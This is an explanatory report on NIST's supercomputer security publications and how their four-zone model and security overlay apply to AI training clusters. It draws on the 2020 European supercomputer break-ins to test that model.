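# NIST's High-Performance Computing Security Architecture Applied to AI Training Clusters

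## What are NIST's supercomputer security documents, and why apply them to AI training clusters?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, and it writes the security guidelines for most federal computer systems. Three of its Special Publications (SPs) cover very large computers. SP 800-223 (February 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones (access, management, computing and data storage) and describes the threats to each. SP 800-234 (May 2026) adapts NIST's standard security requirements to those zones. SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft, applies the same four zones to AI data centers.

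SP 800-223 and SP 800-234 concern high-performance computing (HPC), in which many linked machines work on one large job at once. A company that trains a large AI model also links thousands of machines for one job, but it often rents them from a cloud provider and controls them by sending requests over a network, while the provider's staff maintain the hardware. Guidance for a laboratory's supercomputer may not fit such a cluster.

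### Supercomputers and training clusters

The basic unit of a supercomputer is the compute node. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues explain in *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), the text of SP 800-223, that a node has the same parts as a laptop or an office server but is tuned for heavy calculation. Many nodes carry graphics processing units (GPUs) or other accelerators, chips that speed up particular kinds of arithmetic. Some nodes have no disk and load their operating system over the network each time they start. A system may have a handful of nodes or tens of thousands.

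A fast network connects the nodes to one another and to the storage so that they can work as one computer. It usually supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through that machine's operating system kernel, the core program that normally controls such access. User data sit on a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers and can move terabytes per second. Users mostly work on a login node, separate from the compute nodes, where they prepare jobs and submit them to a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and starts each one when enough nodes are free.

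Take a weather simulation. Each node computes one patch of the atmosphere, then trades the values along its borders with its neighbors before the next time step. Training a neural network has a similar rhythm. In the simplest arrangement every GPU holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the training examples. From that share it computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change each of the model's weights. With N GPUs and equal shares, the cluster then forms the average

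g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

and every copy of the model takes the same step. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. No GPU can go on until it has the average, so one slow link holds up all the others and one dead node can stop the run. Hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, Guo and Tomlinson write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), the draft SP 800-239, and a single failed node can halt a training run of several weeks. Operators therefore save checkpoints, copies of the weights and other training state from which the run can resume. Scientists do the same with long simulations.

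AI clusters differ from supercomputers in several ways. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centers pack accelerators more densely and use less precise arithmetic, with 16 or even 8 bits per number where scientific programs use 32 or 64. Two other differences they list affect security more directly. AI data centers keep much of their data in object storage, where programs read and write whole objects through web requests instead of opening files on a mounted disk. Operators also increasingly use Kubernetes to schedule jobs, where a supercomputer center would typically use Slurm.

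### Slurm, Kubernetes and the control plane

Slurm is the job scheduler most associated with traditional supercomputers. A researcher writes a short script requesting, say, 64 nodes for 12 hours. Slurm queues the request, ranks it against other users' requests according to the site's rules, and starts the program when the nodes become available. The researcher can request machines this way but cannot create or rebuild them.

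Kubernetes was developed around web services, which run without a planned end. It manages containers, which package an application with the libraries and settings it needs so that it runs much the same on different machines. The operating system keeps containers apart, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program in one container reach the others. A user specifies what should be running (eight copies of a container, each with eight GPUs, for example), and Kubernetes finds machines for the copies, starts them and replaces any that fail. Users and software components send their requests to one program, the API server. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a program accepts from other software.

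A rented cluster has another layer below Kubernetes, the provider's control plane, which consists of the services and APIs customers use to create and change machines, networks, storage and permissions. Someone adding a server to a laboratory's supercomputer has to bolt it into a rack and configure it from a management machine, whereas a cloud customer only has to send one authorized web request.

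### Controls, baselines and overlays

NIST states its security requirements as controls, which are numbered and listed in the catalogue SP 800-53. AC-2, for instance, covers managing user accounts, and CM-7(5), an extension of CM-7, allows only approved software to run. Few systems need every control, so in SP 800-53B NIST selects a set of controls, called a baseline, for systems of low, moderate or high impact. An overlay is a baseline adapted to one kind of system. This adaptation, which NIST calls tailoring, can include adding controls, dropping them or explaining how they apply.

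Supercomputer operators had practical reasons to want an overlay. Guo gave examples in *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (2024), a talk to an HPC users' forum. Antivirus scanning is not feasible on storage as large as a supercomputer's. Accounting for all software, as CM-7(5) requires, is "impossible" because users constantly modify and recompile their own programs.

*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), the draft of SP 800-234, starts from the moderate baseline. It keeps all 287 of that baseline's controls and adds AC-10, which limits how many sessions a user may have open at once. It provides guidance or discussion specific to supercomputers for 60 of these 288 controls, including CM-7(5), and leaves the other 228 unchanged.

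### From an executive order to three documents

On 29 July 2015, President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13702, *Creating a National Strategic Computing Initiative* (2015), which set up a federal plan to keep the United States ahead in supercomputing. Its five objectives included building a machine about a hundred times as fast as the 10-petaflop systems of the day (a petaflop is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second) and bringing the technology for simulation closer to the technology for data analysis. None of the objectives concerned security, and the order assigned NIST to work on measurement science for future computing technologies.

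*The National Strategic Computing Initiative* (2016), a set of slides presented in June 2016 by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, acknowledged that security was "Not included in EO (to my embarrassment!)", referring to the executive order. Members of the initiative's Executive Council raised the matter at their first meeting, and security became a sixth objective that cut across the other five. NIST agreed to host a workshop in May 2016. It postponed the workshop in April, when 12 of the 42 speakers it had identified had confirmed, and held a planning meeting instead. The organizers concluded from that meeting that there were security experts and HPC experts, but no community yet of people who were both.

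According to Guo, NIST set up its HPC Security Working Group in the same year. NIST (2023) did not release the draft of the group's first Special Publication, SP 800-223, until 6 February 2023. About 100 people attended a workshop the next month, 41% of them from government, 33% from universities and 21% from industry. NIST published the final text in February 2024. It published a draft of the overlay on 1 May 2025 and the final version, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), on 4 May 2026.

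The AI data center draft followed within three months, on 27 July 2026, with comments open until 25 September. The push for it came from outside the working group, from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson cite that call at the start of their draft.

### The authors and the machines they knew

Fourteen people from eleven institutions wrote SP 800-223. Yang Guo and Ramaswamy Chandramouli work at NIST. Their co-authors came from the Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia national laboratories, the Defense Department's HPC Modernization Program, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Laboratory for Physical Sciences, three universities (Alabama, Florida and South Carolina) and Amazon, where Lowell Wofford worked. The overlay (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) has seventeen authors, none from a cloud provider.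 Argonne and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories, NASA, the Ohio Supercomputer Center and the University of Arkansas joined for the overlay. Neither document has an author from a company known for training frontier AI models. SP 800-239 has only two authors, both at NIST. Guo is from the Computer Security Division, and Bennett Tomlinson is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

National laboratories and university centers typically run their supercomputers with their own staff and divide time on them among researchers. People from such places would probably picture a system with a protected perimeter, and much of SP 800-223 fits that picture. In its design, administrators reach the management servers by a guarded route, ordinary users don't need direct access to those servers, and the management networks stop at the system's perimeter.

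Authorship is weak evidence on its own, however, and some passages in the text point the other way. Guo and colleagues name Kubernetes alongside Slurm as an example of a scheduler, and they allow that the management zone may consist of cloud services. In an appendix on variant designs, they cover virtualized, containerized and cloud systems, and they advise anyone who runs HPC in a cloud to find out which security duties fall to the provider and which to the customer, a division known as shared responsibility. They did consider the cloud, then, but they treated it as a variant and gave it about a page. Similarly, Guo and colleagues write in the overlay's draft that a system that supports multi-tenancy, in which customers or projects that do not trust one another share hardware, may need its own overlay.

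The three texts also differ in kind. Guo and colleagues call SP 800-223 "a conceptual guide, not a checklist of requirements". It mainly provides a reference architecture, a generic description of a supercomputer that gives people a shared vocabulary and a place to start a security analysis. The overlay does consist of requirements, and NIST lists compliance officers among its intended readers. SP 800-239 is a gap analysis. In it, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with supercomputers, list the threats and offer basic recommendations, as groundwork for guidelines that NIST has yet to write. They cover only the computing environment and leave the building, power, cooling, personnel and supply chain to other work.

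Users of the documents do not always observe these distinctions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers templates that build a cluster in line with what it calls the "security requirements" of SP 800-223. The templates give customers a cluster arranged on the zone model, which is useful, but SP 800-223 has no list of rules to comply with.

### The case for carrying the zones over

NIST starts from supercomputers partly because, as Guo and Tomlinson observe, HPC designs strongly influenced today's AI data centers, and supercomputers themselves increasingly train AI models. They also report that the HPC community has received the overlay well, so NIST intends to build on SP 800-223 and SP 800-234 and concentrate on what those documents don't cover. Another reason is that operators of both kinds of machine face similar security problems. They share costly hardware among many users, resist any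 protection that slows it down, and find that commercial security tools suit single computers better than clusters.

Some AI machines already use the zones. NIST's working group page mentions Isambard-AI, a British national AI supercomputer in Bristol, as a system that has adhered to the recommendations of SP 800-223. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), by the Isambard team, makes a slightly narrower claim. It says the team follows the concept of zones and separates the access, management and computing zones both physically and logically, on a system meant for applications that scale to thousands of GPUs. The team also adopted zero trust from the outset, meaning the system checks each user and device instead of relying on a network perimeter, so they evidently did not think zones alone were enough. Isambard-AI is good evidence that the model can work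 on AI hardware when the operator controls the whole machine, but much weaker evidence that it can work on rented hardware.

For rented hardware, AWS describes how a customer can build all four zones from its cloud services. This vendor's guide to its own products makes it plausible that each zone has a matching cloud service, but it doesn't show whether the boundaries between those services hold as well as those inside a laboratory's supercomputer.

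The Foundation for American Innovation raises similar doubts about general standards, including SP 800-53. Its *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where their assumptions about architecture and enforcement fail for AI. Wofford, the Amazon co-author of SP 800-223, addressed the comparison with HPC directly in a talk listed as "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?" on the agenda for NIST's July workshop on AI data center security (NIST, 2026). A walled garden suits an owner who decides where the access points go. On a rented cluster, the provider has built most of them, and a researcher starting a training job, an engineer adding nodes and a script changing permissions may all send their requests to the same APIs. It is unclear which assumptions of the zone model still hold there.

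## What is in each of the four zones, and what threatens it?

The assumptions behind the four zones are easiest to see by following a single job. Suppose a researcher wants to run a weather simulation on 64 nodes of a university supercomputer laid out as Guo and colleagues describe in SP 800-223.

### One job, from login to saved output

The researcher connects from a laptop to a login node in the access zone using SSH (Secure Shell), a program that provides an encrypted command line on a remote machine. The login node checks the researcher's credentials against a user directory in the management zone. The input data, perhaps a few terabytes of satellite readings, come in through a data transfer node, also in the access zone, which writes them to the parallel file system in the data storage zone.

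Back on the login node, the researcher compiles the program, tests it briefly and submits the job to the scheduler, which runs on a server in the management zone. When 64 nodes come free, the scheduler starts the program on them under the researcher's user name. These nodes are in the computing zone, but they have already received their operating system and settings from the management zone. They use the high-speed network to read the input from the data storage zone and to trade border values with one another at every time step.

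Some systems put a burst buffer, a layer of fast storage, between the nodes and the parallel file system. It fetches the input before the job begins and copies the results out after it ends, so the nodes spend less time waiting for disks. With or without the buffer, the output ends up in the data storage zone. The researcher draws maps from it on a visualization node in the access zone and downloads the ones worth keeping. Because some sites delete files from the parallel file system once they reach a certain age, the raw output has to move to campaign storage, which is slower but more reliable and keeps a project's data for years.

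The job used all four zones, but the researcher logged in to only one of them.

### The access zone

Everyone, including administrators, enters through the access zone. It contains login, visualization and data transfer nodes, and may also contain web portals that let people use the system from a browser. Because it is the only zone that connects directly to outside networks, Guo and colleagues list floods of traffic, scanning, password guessing, session hijacking and interception between the user and the machine among its threats. Web portals are also exposed to attacks such as code injection and defacement. Data transfer nodes often operate without an ordinary firewall, because inspecting every packet would slow down large transfers.

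Other threats come from authorized users. They download code and data from the internet, some of which may be malicious without their knowing it. They run heavy calculations on login nodes meant for light work. They can also see the commands and jobs of other users on the same node, and a network port that one user opens may be accessible to the others. A researcher who starts a data-analysis server on a login node without setting a password has probably shared it with everyone logged in there.

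Guo and colleagues are less worried about this zone than its exposure might suggest, because login nodes work much like office servers and can run ordinary security products. They also recommend multi-factor authentication, which they call a proven method. It requires users to confirm their identity in more than one way, such as with a password and a code from a phone.

### The management zone

The management zone contains the servers that keep the rest of the machine running. Some run the scheduler, assign network addresses, synchronize clocks and hold the user directory. Others store system-wide logs, the operating system images that nodes load, and a database of how each node should be configured. A process periodically compares the nodes with that database and corrects any that differ.

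Only administrators may log in to the management zone. In the design that Guo and colleagues describe, they first log in to the access zone and then pass an extra check, for example at a bastion host, a hardened machine that serves as the only entry point. Even fewer people can reach the configuration systems, because a change there spreads to every node.

The threat NIST stresses most is privilege escalation, in which someone with ordinary rights gains an administrator's. Programs such as the scheduler act on behalf of users but run with high privileges of their own. The scheduler has to accept requests from every user and be able to start a program as any of them. The separation between ordinary users and the management servers is therefore incomplete, because users who can't log in to those servers still send input to one of them, through commands or an API, every time they submit a job.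 If the scheduler has a flaw in how it reads those requests, a user can exploit it to act with the scheduler's privileges.

### The computing zone

Many users share the compute nodes, either at the same time or in turn, and Guo and colleagues regard this sharing as a major threat. One user's program may leave data in a node's memory that the next user can read. It may also leak information through a side channel, a physical trace of the computation such as its timing, which another user on the node can use to work out what the program is doing. Where users run containers, a program may escape from its container into the host.

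Many of the problems in this zone come from mistakes or misuse rather than attacks. A configuration error or a bug in a researcher's code can use up a shared resource and slow or stop the system for everyone. People also run programs unrelated to the system's purpose.

Users' programs normally run without special privileges and have to ask the kernel for anything sensitive, so the kernel can refuse. RDMA lets traffic between nodes bypass this check, along with protections such as SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may access. Guo and colleagues add that some of these fast technologies may not have been thoroughly tested for security, and that their speed makes suspicious activity hard to spot.

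### The data storage zone

A parallel file system is a cluster in which some servers keep the metadata (names, owners, dates and the location of each piece of a file) and others hold the pieces on arrays of dozens of disks. Each compute node loads client software into its kernel so it can use the whole store like a local disk. Campaign storage and archives, which may keep finished data for decades, are separate and cheaper. Burst buffers can be inside the compute nodes, where their total speed grows with the number of nodes, or on separate machines that several nodes share, which makes them easier to maintain.

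The threats to data are deletion, corruption, the insertion of false data and exposure. Metadata alone can expose information, as when a file name includes a patient's name. The size of the storage system makes these threats worse. With so many disks, some will fail, and a legitimate user can tie up the file system just by listing a directory with millions of files. Sites often keep no backup of users' data, so a researcher who deletes the wrong directory may lose it for good. After a break-in, investigators may find it infeasible to copy the disks.

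Some threats are not specific to one zone. Guo and colleagues mention fire, flood, insiders, and a supply chain with few manufacturers. They also consider the pursuit of speed a source of weakness, because centers spend their money on the best single machine they can build and rarely have a spare.

### Three kinds of network

Guo and colleagues rely heavily on separate physical networks for access control. The management network carries administrators' commands, including those to a small controller inside each server that works independently of the main processor. An administrator can use that controller to switch a frozen machine off and on or to install a different operating system. Anyone else who could reach the controller could do the same, so only authorized administrators get access to this network.

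The high-performance network connects compute nodes to one another and to storage, and carries the RDMA traffic. Sites may add auxiliary networks, such as a user network that connects the access zone to the compute nodes so that people can log in to the nodes running their jobs.

Guo and colleagues give several reasons for the arrangement. Each network is private and has its own range of addresses, so traffic stays on its own network and is easier to monitor. Only machines that need a network are connected to it. If one network fails, administrators can use another to find out why. Performance is probably also a reason, though they do not list it, because a firewall between the nodes would have to inspect an enormous volume of traffic, while leaving out a cable does not slow traffic.

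But a machine connected to two networks could bridge them. A compute node connects to the high-performance network, to another for maintenance and often to a third for users. Separate cables keep the traffic apart as long as the node's operating system is secure, but much less reliably once an intruder controls it.

### What the model depends on

One of the four assumptions behind this design is that only the access zone faces outside, so a center can concentrate its defenses on a handful of machines and keep thousands of compute nodes free of defenses that would slow them. Even a well-run site may make exceptions, such as letting internal machines download software through a proxy or send logs to a monitoring system elsewhere. Guo and colleagues warn that the proxy in particular needs care. Another assumption is that ordinary users never reach the management servers directly, which holds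 with the qualification about the scheduler.

The other two are less obvious to anyone used to office computers or web services. For most of these file systems, the machine that mounts the file system (attaches it so that its files appear as local ones) enforces the permissions. When user 1042 asks to open a file, the compute node's operating system has already identified the user, and the storage servers accept that identification. This is fast, and it is safe while the center controls every node, but someone who attaches their own machine can claim to be any user. Guo and colleagues write that such a machine would have complete control of all the data in the file system and might gain privileges in other zones. They therefore advise against mounting a file system outside its security boundary unless the protocol itself authenticates users.

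The last assumption concerns root, the administrator account with full control of a Unix or Linux machine. Depending on the configuration, root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the HPC zones. This is partly because root can pose as any user of that node, and so can read that user's files and alter programs the user will later run on other nodes.

It also means that the computing zone and the data storage zone are divided mostly by function. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can effectively separate the storage from the machines it serves in terms of administrators' privileges. The barriers meant to stop an attacker are the outer perimeter and the one around the management zone.

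### The recommendations

Guo and colleagues highly recommend three measures: separate networks, cleaning compute nodes between jobs, and fine-grained control over who can read which data.

Cleaning, or sanitization, means removing what the last job left behind. A center can reset the GPUs, reboot the node, validate its firmware and check that nobody has changed critical files. These steps keep expensive hardware from running jobs, so Guo and colleagues leave each center to decide how much time it can spare for them.

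NIST points out that encrypting a whole file system protects data from outsiders but does not keep users out of each other's files. Using a separate key for each user or group does, and it also keeps out the system's administrators, who don't have the key. NIST does not discuss the fact that a program generally has to decrypt data before it can compute with them, so an intruder with root on that node can read them from memory. To detect tampering, NIST suggests hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when a file changes. Hashes help only if the intruder cannot also replace the stored fingerprint. For malware, NIST proposes scanning files when someone writes them and again in batches when someone reads them, instead of scanning the whole store.

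They warn that a container may bring in vulnerable software that the site's auditing tools cannot inspect, and that the software that runs and places containers can have flaws or unprotected APIs. But a carefully configured container can also restrict a program to the files, network connections and kernel functions it needs. They recommend auditing the contents of containers and training users to build programs with the libraries already on the system, which often run faster.

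NIST recommends that centers measure how much each security tool slows the machine, design security in from the start, and apply different rules to outward-facing, internal and backend nodes. Most configuration standards are for single servers or desktops, but three national laboratories worked with the Defense Information Systems Agency to write one for supercomputers.

### The break-ins of May 2020

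A series of break-ins at European supercomputing centers came to light in May 2020, nearly four years before NIST published its final threat analysis. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) calls them the most egregious of numerous breaches of HPC systems and puts the interruption at "hours and perhaps days", but it lasted much longer at many centers. ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, was offline from 11 to 21 May, according to its operators' *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020). Two machines at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany came back only in mid-June. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* cites a German journalist's count of at least nine supercomputers attacked in Germany.

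*Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, by Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues from Karlsruhe, gives the clearest technical account of attacks on HPC systems. In every attack it describes, the intruders logged in through SSH with credentials stolen from a legitimate user. Many researchers log in with a pair of keys instead of a password. The public key goes on each supercomputer, and the private key stays with the researcher, who ought to protect it with a passphrase. Some had left the passphrase empty, so anyone who copied the private key file could log in.

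Once in, the intruders exploited a software flaw to become root. They installed a backdoor, a small program with the setuid setting, which made it run with its owner's privileges. Because root owned the file, any user who started it had root's powers. At several sites the file had the innocuous name ".fonts", and a companion called ".low" erased traces from the logs.

The attackers also searched for more credentials. Buchmüller and colleagues list command histories, password hashes, private keys and password manager databases among what the attackers took. In slides on the same work, Buchmüller (2020) adds that the attackers tampered with the SSH programs themselves. To find their next target, they read login records and users' SSH settings, which typically include a list of the other machines an account has connected to.

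That list was valuable because researchers rarely use only one supercomputer. James Davenport, a mathematician who ran the University of Bath's response, explains in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) that people start on their university's machine and work up to larger ones, and that heavy users hold accounts on as many as they can. Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 400 users. He believed the intruders had reached it by "leapfrogging" from other centers where some of those users had accounts. The director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich likewise said in *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (LRZ, 2020) that the attackers jumped from local computers to the supercomputer, and then from center to center.

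Buchmüller dates many of the compromises to between November 2019 and March 2020, so the intruders had weeks or months before anyone raised a general alarm. The warning also spread slowly. According to Davenport, the center at Jülich told the manufacturer, Cray, in Germany, which told Cray's British office, which told ARCHER's operators. At Bath, a spam filter then caught the incident team's emails.

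### What remains uncertain

Investigators have not settled how the intruders gained root access. Buchmüller reports two exploit programs, found on two different systems, that seemed to derive from public demonstration code for known Linux flaws. Six years later, Davenport wrote that the flaw used at Bath had apparently been a zero-day, one with no fix available at the time, and that people without security clearance still did not know what it was. Both may be right, since Buchmüller thought the attackers had a collection of exploits that they kept up to date. Prompt patching would have blocked only some of these exploits, and it is hard on a supercomputer. Bath updated Balena once a year because emptying the machine of running jobs could take a week or more.

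The motive is also unclear. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research data centers, described two incidents in which intruders used academic machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, and said the two "may or may not be correlated", as SecurityWeek reported. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) argues that they were, partly because both involved logins from the same compromised machine at a university in Kraków. But Buchmüller and colleagues found no mining software on most of the affected systems, and Davenport suspected that the mining was camouflage. The Leibniz director considered both mining and the theft of coronavirus research unproven as motives. It seems safest to treat the break-ins as a campaign to gain access to systems, for a purpose nobody has established.

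Before these incidents, another campaign had infected large HPC clusters with a backdoor called Kobalos, which the security company ESET (2021) analyzed. On most of the infected systems, the intruders had also replaced the SSH program with one that recorded users' passwords. ESET and its partners at CERN could not link the two campaigns.

### How well the threat list fits

The 2020 break-ins support much of the analysis in SP 800-223. SP 800-223 calls privilege escalation particularly damaging on an HPC system, and in 2020 it let attackers use one researcher's stolen key to steal many more. The Leibniz center, in a statement quoted in Duo's *Stolen Credentials Behind Supercomputing Attacks*, blamed the combination of unprotected keys and a flaw that gave administrator rights after a regular login. NIST also lists the misuse of computing time, which the break-ins involved if the mining was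 real.

The analysis fits the 2020 attacks less well at the perimeter. Guo and colleagues give repeated login attempts and password guessing as examples of attacks on authentication, but in those cases the attacker does not yet have the credential. The 2020 attackers already had it, and their logins looked like a colleague's. Separate networks would not have kept them out of the login nodes, which exist to admit users. The model also describes a single system and barely covers what lies outside it, whereas the intruders came from researchers' laptops and other supercomputers, which a center cannot inspect. As Davenport notes, an administrator holds a user's public key but cannot tell whether the private key has a passphrase or which machine it is on.

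Multi-factor authentication, which Guo and colleagues do recommend, addresses this because a stolen key no longer works alone. British research software engineers debated it two weeks after the break-ins. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record a worry that it might be overkill and a reply that it would limit movement from one compromised system to another. ARCHER began to require a password as well as a key. Self-service requests from its users rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, mostly because every user had to reset a password and upload a new key. RWTH Aachen University, in Germany, made a second factor compulsory on its cluster only in January 2024, according to RWTH Aachen IT Center's *Cluster security* (2024).

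At Karlsruhe, Buchmüller and colleagues went further by moving the list of public keys that may open an account to a central service outside the supercomputer. The list normally sits in a file in the user's home directory, so an intruder who can write to that directory can add their own key. A person's key now works for one hour after they log in with a one-time code and a password.

When Karlsruhe banned all SSH keys in June, it cut off automated workflows, because programs that submit jobs at night have nobody at hand to type in a code. It therefore created a separate kind of key that works at any time without a second factor. Buchmüller and colleagues recognized that such a key would attract thieves, so an administrator must approve each one before it is used. Each key can run only a single command, from one address or a small range of addresses, and expires after a month.

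## What does the security overlay ask for in each zone?

SP 800-234, NIST's overlay, turns parts of SP 800-223 into rules that an auditor can check. It also exempts supercomputers from parts of the standard baseline that would slow them down or interrupt their jobs. It addresses several dozen questions, one control at a time, including the one the Karlsruhe team faced about how often researchers should authenticate on a machine where much of the work runs unattended.

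### How to read the overlay

In SP 800-53B, Ross and Pillitteri give guidance on writing overlays for particular communities, technologies and operating environments. The HPC overlay is built around a table with one row for each of its 288 controls. Four of the rows in the draft look like this:

| Control | Moderate baseline | All zones | Access | Management | Computing | Data storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
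| AC-2, account management | | D | G | G | G | GD |
| AC-10, concurrent sessions | N | GD | -- | -- | -- | -- |
| SC-4, information in shared resources | | -- | -- | -- | G | -- |
| SC-7, boundary protection | | -- | -- | -- | -- | -- |

G stands for supplemental guidance and D for discussion. Two dashes mean NIST has added nothing, and N marks a control from outside the moderate baseline. Entries under "all zones" also apply in each zone, so AC-10's GD applies in every zone despite the dashes that follow it.

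The AC-2 row specifies who may enter each zone. The D under "all zones" refers to a general remark that an account's role should determine which zones it can reach. The access zone is open to every authorized account, and the management zone only to system administrators. In the computing zone, administrators may log in anywhere, but users may log in only to the nodes the scheduler has assigned to them. The researcher with the weather simulation could therefore log in only to the job's 64 nodes. Only administrators may log in to the data storage zone. Users reach their files through an API instead, such as a file system mounted on the node where they are working.

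Guidance generally states what operators should do or may omit, while discussion gives reasons and options, though Guo and colleagues don't always follow this distinction. Of the tailored controls, 24 have guidance for at least one zone and 37 have only discussion. The difference could matter in an audit, where a center that doesn't back up some of its storage, for instance, can cite only a discussion to justify that choice.

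Those numbers add up to 61, one more than NIST's count of 60. NIST probably left out AC-10 because the overlay adds that control to the baseline rather than adapting an existing one.

Zone-by-zone tailoring is a smaller part of the overlay than the table's layout suggests. Only 12 of the tailored controls have an entry for a particular zone. The others address the machine as a whole, although a few, such as those on logging, still rank the zones in their text. The overlay leaves five control families unchanged: incident response, media protection, personnel security, acquisition, and supply chain. It also leaves SC-7, the control on boundary protection, unchanged, even though the four-zone design depends heavily on its perimeter.

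### The draft and the final version

The wording of the controls here comes from the May 2025 draft, and NIST may have revised some of it for the final version of May 2026. Guo and colleagues first asked for comments on the draft by 3 July 2025 and later extended the deadline to 4 August. *NIST 800-234*, Guo, Lee and colleagues' abstract for a panel at the SC25 supercomputing conference, lists Wofford of Amazon alongside three of the overlay's authors. A cloud provider therefore took part in the public discussion, but not in writing the overlay.

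The final version keeps the draft's title, seventeen authors, moderate baseline and count of 60 tailored controls. Its abstract (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) differs from the draft's in three noticeable ways. It moves AI training from first to last in the list of uses for supercomputers, after simulations and data analysis. It adds a sentence about specialized hardware, fast networks and "intricate user environments" that calls high performance a fundamental requirement. It also names the intended readers, including system administrators and managers of government programs. The new order of uses may be only an editor's choice, but it suits the text, since none of the draft's tailored controls mentions AI.

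### Stricter rules for management and storage

Most of the entries that tighten the baseline protect the management and data storage zones. The clearest example is AC-17(4), which governs privileged commands given remotely. The draft recommends that administrators reach the management zone by an approved route, such as a gateway or bastion host, that is separate from the routes users take. One example it gives is separate networks or VLANs "for login access and API access to the Management Zone". A VLAN, or virtual local area network, divides traffic through switch configuration instead of extra cabling. It costs less than the separate physical networks of SP 800-223, but anyone who gains control of a switch can remove the separation.

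The overlay mentions API access, probably because users send job requests to the scheduler through an API. A separate network keeps those requests away from the administrators' logins but doesn't protect against flaws in the scheduler itself.

AC-3, the control on enforcing access rights, has one sentence of guidance for all zones: privileges granted in one zone "may not be automatically cascaded to another zone". This is probably a prohibition, since it is written as guidance, but "may not" could also mean that cascading sometimes doesn't happen. An auditor would want clearer wording.

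Under AC-6(5), administrators with root access should use separate user accounts, not root, to run ordinary computing jobs. They may still run maintenance, such as rolling upgrades, through the scheduler with root privileges. This is convenient on a machine with thousands of nodes, but it makes the scheduler a more valuable target because a program it starts can then have full control of a node.

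The overlay's CM-11 entry, on user-installed software, bars unprivileged user software from the management and data storage zones. CM-7(1) requires a periodic review of which functions a system needs. Guo and colleagues set the maximum interval at one year and suggest quarterly reviews for the management and access zones, which are sensitive and change often.

Storage server administrators must also reauthenticate periodically. The guidance on this control, IA-11, contains the only "must" in the overlay's supplemental guidance, which otherwise uses "should", "may" or "can".

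These measures keep people off the storage servers, but no entry in the overlay directly addresses an intruder who has root on a compute node and uses that node to request files in another user's name.

### Clearing accelerators between users

The overlay tightens SC-4 specifically for the computing zone. This control requires a system to prevent information from leaking through shared resources, and the overlay applies it to GPUs and other accelerators. Operators should make sure that one user's data are gone from an accelerator before the next user gets it. Clearing the node's main memory isn't enough, because an accelerator has its own memory. In SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson warn of the same danger when tenants use an AI data center's hardware one after another.

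The overlay's SC-4 guidance is narrower than SP 800-223's recommendation to clean up between jobs, because it sets a specific requirement only for accelerators. The catalogue's unmodified SC-4 control still applies to main memory and local disks, but the operator has to work out what it requires for them.

### Two factors at the entrance

The overlay leaves IA-2, the general control on identifying users, unchanged and adapts three of its extensions, including IA-2(1), which requires multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts, and IA-2(2), which requires it for ordinary ones. Under the guidance for both, everyone should use multi-factor authentication to enter the HPC system, but later connections between nodes may omit it if the user keeps the same identity. Changing identity inside the system should require multi-factor authentication again, and an organization may also require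 it at the border of a particular zone.

This relaxes the baseline inside the machine. Guo and colleagues give no explicit reason in these two entries, although under IA-1 they suggest treating movement within the system as single sign-on, where one login covers several services. The reason is presumably practical, since a program that opens connections among 64 nodes cannot type in a code for each one.

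The rule on changing identity would have done little against the intruders of 2020 once they were inside. Requiring a second factor when a user changes identity stops someone who has stolen an administrator's password, but not someone who becomes root through a software flaw, because that route bypasses the login.

The third extension, IA-2(12), covers Personal Identity Verification (PIV) cards, the smart cards that federal employees use. A center that checks the card at the access zone should not ask for it again inside. It may also accept other forms of multi-factor authentication from outsiders, because supercomputers have a large and varied set of users, many of whom have no PIV card.

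### Sessions that outlast the working day

IA-11 covers re-authentication, which office systems often require after a set time. Guo and colleagues write that supercomputer operators often set this time "to infinity" because connections within and between zones last a long time, and a password prompt can cut off a visualization, a debugging session or a series of downloads. In the computing zone, it can stop a job. Guo and colleagues suggest using a screen lock instead. This exception applies to users in the access and computing zones, while administrators in the management zone re-authenticate as they would on any other system. Once users are in the system, their requests for files need no further authorization.

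AC-2(5) covers logging out idle users. In the computing zone, a user may seem idle when a node is only waiting for another node to finish its part, and logging the user out then can make the job hang. The guidance is therefore to leave users logged in there as long as they have jobs running. For login nodes, the guidance suggests programs such as GNU Screen and tmux, which keep a user's work running after the connection closes so that the user can return to it later. Where people use them, the center can log out idle users without interrupting their work.

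The overlay treats AC-12, the control on ending sessions, similarly. Cutting off an interactive session ends its job, and the user loses their place in the queue, so centers generally wait longer than an office would before ending a session. Guo and colleagues again suggest the screen lock as a safeguard, but only where the center controls the computers people connect from. University centers seldom control visiting researchers' laptops.

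The overlay adds AC-10, which limits simultaneous sessions. This formally makes the requirements stricter, but the guidance is mostly permissive. A center may set a higher maximum than an office would and vary it by zone, and the limit applies only to interactive sessions. The main effect is that operators must choose a maximum, preferably after assessing the risk.

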